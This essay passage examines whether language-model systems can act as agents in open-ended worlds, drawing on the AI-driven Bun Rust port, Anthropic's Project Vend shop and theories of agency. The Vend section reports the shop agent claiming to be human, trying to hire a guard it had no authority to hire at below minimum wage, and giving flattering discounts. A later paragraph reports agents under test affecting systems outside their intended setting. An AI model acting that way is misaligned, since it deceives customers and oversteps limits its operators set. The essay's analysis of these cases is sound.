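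The old program largely determined what the new one had to do. For any input, a developer could run both versions and compare the results, and Bun already had a large suite of tests. Sumner set up four groups of 16 Claude agents to work in parallel. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, they rewrote 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and each change went through two adversarial reviews. At first none of the new code would compile, meaning the computer couldn't turn it into a working program. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors.

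*The Rustification of Bun* puts the whole job at 11 days and about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers. Sumner thought a small team would have needed a full year. In May, devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*, which gives a higher line count, reported that the new version passed 99.8 percent of the tests. In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices.

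The port fits Jaeger's view well, since he agrees that programs outperform people at many well-defined tasks, and people did much of the work of defining this one. Sumner designed the procedure, barred slow commands and divided up the work differently when it was going too slowly. He also had to decide whether to use the result. In May he still saw "a very high chance" that he would throw it all out, and no test in the suite could determine whether Bun ought to change languages.

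But even the port wasn't completely specified. Users rely on behaviour that no test covers, and two programs that give the same results can differ in how easy they are to maintain. If problems vary in how well-defined they are, it is hard to see why programs should handle only the most well-defined ones.

### A shop without one

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which Claude ran a new shop, with help from the evaluation company Andon Labs. The shop had no older version to match or test suite to pass.

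In the first phase, in spring 2025, a Claude Sonnet 3.7 model nicknamed Claudius managed a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who messaged it on Slack. It could search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesalers without telling Claudius.

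Claudius quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, and announced a pre-order service when another employee suggested one. But it lost money. Anthropic reports that a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. For a time it also claimed to be a person, and promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie when it delivered goods.

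Some of these mistakes look like failures to see what was relevant, as Jaeger would expect, but in two cases somebody had already pointed out the relevant fact. A customer told Claudius that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero right next to a refrigerator where employees could get it free, and Claudius went on doing so. An employee asked why it gave a discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99 percent of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point, later announced that it would abolish discount codes, and was offering them again within days. It gave a definite answer about the discounts but didn't stick with it, so it failed the test that pbloem proposed for agents.

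The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had customer records and a web browser, and it could see what each item had cost. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business opened branches in New York and London. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after a second agent was added as chief executive, but that agent approved requests for lenient treatment eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the shop made money despite this agent.

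Staff could still lead the agents into mistakes. The two agents were about to agree a fixed price for a large January delivery of onions until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, but when an employee reported thefts, it tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius ended up announcing that a man called Mihir was the new chief executive.

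Few human shopkeepers would have known about the onion law, but most would have wondered about Mihir. The experiment was also unusually hard in that many customers were trying to trick the shopkeeper. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to the required checks. This gives Jaeger some support, since the model did better after people specified more of the problem for it. But companies write procedures and checklists for human employees for the same reason. The models also improved between the phases, so the results don't show how much the procedures contributed. Anthropic also suspects that training the models to be helpful made them treat customers like friends. If so, part of the trouble was a conflict between pleasing people and making a profit, which could also arise in a small world.

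### From words to commands

When Claudius changed the price of the fruit, the network computed probabilities and the sampler selected tokens, as they do for a joke or a poem. The difference came afterwards, from software around the model that looks for commands in an agreed format. If the selected tokens spell out an instruction to set a price to 2.95, the software changes the price at the checkout and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. Without this software, the same tokens would only be displayed on a screen. For a language model, Karnofsky's distinction between displaying an answer and acting on it therefore depends on what people connect to the model.

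A single draw can have more serious consequences when the model's output is executed. Although a reasoning model can retract a sentence, it can't always reverse an order once the goods have shipped. If one command in a thousand goes badly wrong because the sampler selects an unlucky token, the chance of at least one such error over 1,000 commands is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent.

Even a chatbot without tools can affect the world through its users. Jaeger mentions this route, along with a robot's motors. In the first phase of the shop, Claudius emailed requests for restocking, and people filled the refrigerator. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, describes smart glasses that guide a person through a task while that person does the physical work.

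In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents under test had affected real systems outside their intended setting that year. This undermines Jaeger's prediction that AI programs would stay "confined to the symbolic realm" for the foreseeable future and rely on human beings to mediate their effect on the world. He can still point out that people built the computers and the connections between them, but nobody has to approve or carry out each command.

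Effects on the outside world show a system's causal reach, but they don't establish that it is an agent. A falling branch can black out a town, and a loaded die connected to the shop's checkout would change real prices, though neither is an agent. A prisoner who spends years planning an escape but never gets to try it is an agent with almost no reach. The causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed is more informative. If an agent breaks into a system to get a password, it should not break in when it already has the password. If it does so anyway, the break-in shows its reach but is weak evidence that it was trying to get the password.

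A system's effects do matter for what it can learn. If Claudius wrote that a cube cost $40 and was wrong, it couldn't discover the error from the sentence alone, but it might from an invoice. Chai and Railton treat action as a way of probing the world, because the outcome can conflict with what the agent expected.

### What else an agent might need

In *AIs and Humans with Agency*, the mathematician David Mumford (2026) defines agency as "the power to act in the real world". He says that language models have answered questions and solved well-described problems but haven't yet made decisions that affect the real world. His own examples seem to contradict this. One is OpenClaw, a personal assistant that answered emails and sometimes deleted important files. Another is Claudius, though his account of it differs from Anthropic's. He says that the cubes didn't sell, which bankrupted the account,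 while Anthropic says that the shop sold them below cost.

Mumford's argument makes more sense as a demand for social understanding. At around four or five, children grasp that other people have their own thoughts and wishes, and start to play together in ways that everyone enjoys. He thinks an office assistant needs the same ability, and should begin as an apprentice that gets to know its colleagues. He compares current language models to the back of the human brain, which handles the senses, and says they lack anything like the frontal lobe, which handles planning and movement. He proposes connecting a single language model to many planning modules, one for each job.

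The Mihir episode supports Mumford, since a shopkeeper with a better grasp of people's motives would have suspected a joke. But his standard fits colleagues better than agents in general, because a fox stalking a rabbit is an agent and doesn't make joint plans with anyone. Mumford also doubts that deep learning, the method behind language models, is suited to forming plans. The Bun port is some evidence against this, though Sumner supplied the overall plan.

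Chai and Railton describe agency as a profile of seven capacities that systems can have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They don't draw a single line between agents and non-agents. A sponge larva that swims toward light and a robotic vacuum cleaner both rank low. Early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts, while a system that looks up film times, reads reviews, considers what you usually like and buys a ticket ranks higher.

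Chai and Railton use "decision-making" to mean selecting and initiating behaviour on the basis of expected value "or other criteria". A sampler does select something, and "other criteria" is broad enough that it might include token probabilities. But a sampler doesn't represent the surroundings, have a goal or form expectations about what its selection will lead to, so on its own it would have only a small part of the profile.

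Chai and Railton contrast AlphaGo's well-defined game with "a genuinely open world", where good measures of success are scarce and disputed. They treat the open world as a challenge for building agents with general abilities, not as a condition of agency. They still count a specialist such as AlphaGo as an agent, which abucci would have to reject.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) sets a stricter minimum. To be an agent, a system must have perception, lasting commitments, a way of weighing what matters at the moment, limits on what it may do, and feedback that revises all of these. A language model may reason fluently without lasting commitments, and adding memory and tools doesn't guarantee that the parts work together in the right way.

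Among the systems that qualify, Ferreira distinguishes forms of agency by whether the system acts under a mandate, meaning a revocable authority to act on somebody's behalf. He classes a coding agent that works for a developer as delegated, and a program that learns a game by playing against itself as autonomous. The game program may interact only with a board, while the coding agent may have access to a company's servers. An autonomous agent therefore doesn't need a large world or much reach.

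Ferreira thinks most current systems are poor at deciding whether anything needs doing. In his example, a personal assistant notices a critical warning from the user's work, several messages about a school event and an alert that the user hasn't moved for hours. It has to decide which to mention first, and nothing in the signals settles this. If one of the messages said that a child was on the way to hospital, the order would change. This is a small version of Jaeger's problem of relevance, but Ferreira treats it as something engineers can work on. His paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence that they will succeed.

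### Worlds too big for the learner

Researchers in reinforcement learning also measure a world by comparing its size with the learner's. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Javed said in an earlier talk that such an agent couldn't represent the best policy even with unlimited data, according to a summary by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta.

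Suppose a program has to find its way around a maze with a million squares and no regular pattern. Recording the best of four moves takes two bits per square, or two million bits for the whole maze. If the program has only 100,000 bits of memory, it can store the right move for 50,000 squares, or 5 percent of them. It does best by learning the squares near its current position and overwriting the ones it has left behind. If it stops learning, it will have no stored moves to follow once it leaves the squares it has already learned.

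Claudius similarly needed notes to run the shop, because the full history of the business would have been too long for the model to process at once. Keeping notes partly makes up for frozen parameters, but the model has to write down the right things and then act on them. The return of the discount codes suggests that Claudius did this badly.

The big world hypothesis is only about size, and the maze is too big for the program. Jaeger would still count the maze as a small world because it is fully specified.

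Size and specification are harder to separate when the learner is part of the world. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. The rules fit in two sentences, yet patterns of cells can carry out any computation, so a whole agent could exist as a pattern on the grid. The paper proves that such an agent is always limited by its capacity, however large, and observes only part of its surroundings.

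MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* gives a reason why an agent that is part of its world can't have a perfect model of that world. The model would have to include every detail of the agent, so it would be as big as the whole agent and leave no room for anything else.

This is a problem for Jaeger because, as he explains it, a world can't be formalized when "a limited observer" could never express every possible problem in exact terms. An agent inside the Game of Life is a limited observer. Someone outside could write down all the rules, but the agent couldn't work through every problem its world might present. By this explanation, an algorithm can be in a large world even though that world is itself an algorithm. Jaeger could reply that he means something vaguer than a shortage of memory, a remainder of meaning that no formal description captures. He would then need to show that organisms have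 access to this remainder and programs don't.

The big world hypothesis is open to doubt. A big world can still be easy to compress. If the maze followed a simple pattern, such as "always turn left at a junction", the program would need only a few bits. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the hypothesis with the idea that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality. If they are converging, a model trained on enough varied experience might transfer to new situations without further learning. Javed and Sutton expect the gap to persist because the world also becomes more complex as computing power grows. For example, a shopkeeper with a better model may face customers and competitors who also have better models.

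Lewandowski and colleagues tested how well networks keep adapting. They rewarded behaviour that became more complex while staying predictable from past experience, so a system that stopped learning would do worse. Ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simplified, linear ones did better as they grew. The test was artificial, and a chatbot can also adapt through the text in its prompt, but the result is a reason to doubt that making a network bigger is enough to keep it adapting.

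### What a successful shopkeeper would settle

Suppose a future model runs a shop for two years in a town that its training text never mentions. Its owners give it money and a general aim but no checklists, and they don't rescue it. It notices that a road closure has changed who walks past, so it stops selling lunches and opens a repair counter, and it keeps to the new plan when customers complain. A new kind of tax is introduced after its training, and it works out by itself that the tax matters.

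That would be strong evidence against Jaeger's claim that algorithms can't deal with ill-defined problems. He couldn't credit the people who wrote the training text with spotting the road closure or the tax. He could credit them only with the model's general habits of thought, and human shopkeepers also learn theirs from other people. abucci would have to accept that the system could set up its own small worlds and notice when they no longer fitted. Comparing the model's results under ordinary sampling and greedy decoding would show whether the random draws had contributed anything.

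Running the shop successfully wouldn't settle whether it mattered to the model. Barandiaran and Almendros could still say that nothing was at stake for the model, since a bankruptcy wouldn't change its parameters, and Keshet could say that its messages meant nothing to it. A failure would settle even less, since many people who open shops go out of business, and a model might fail because it kept poor notes or because its training had made it give discounts too readily.
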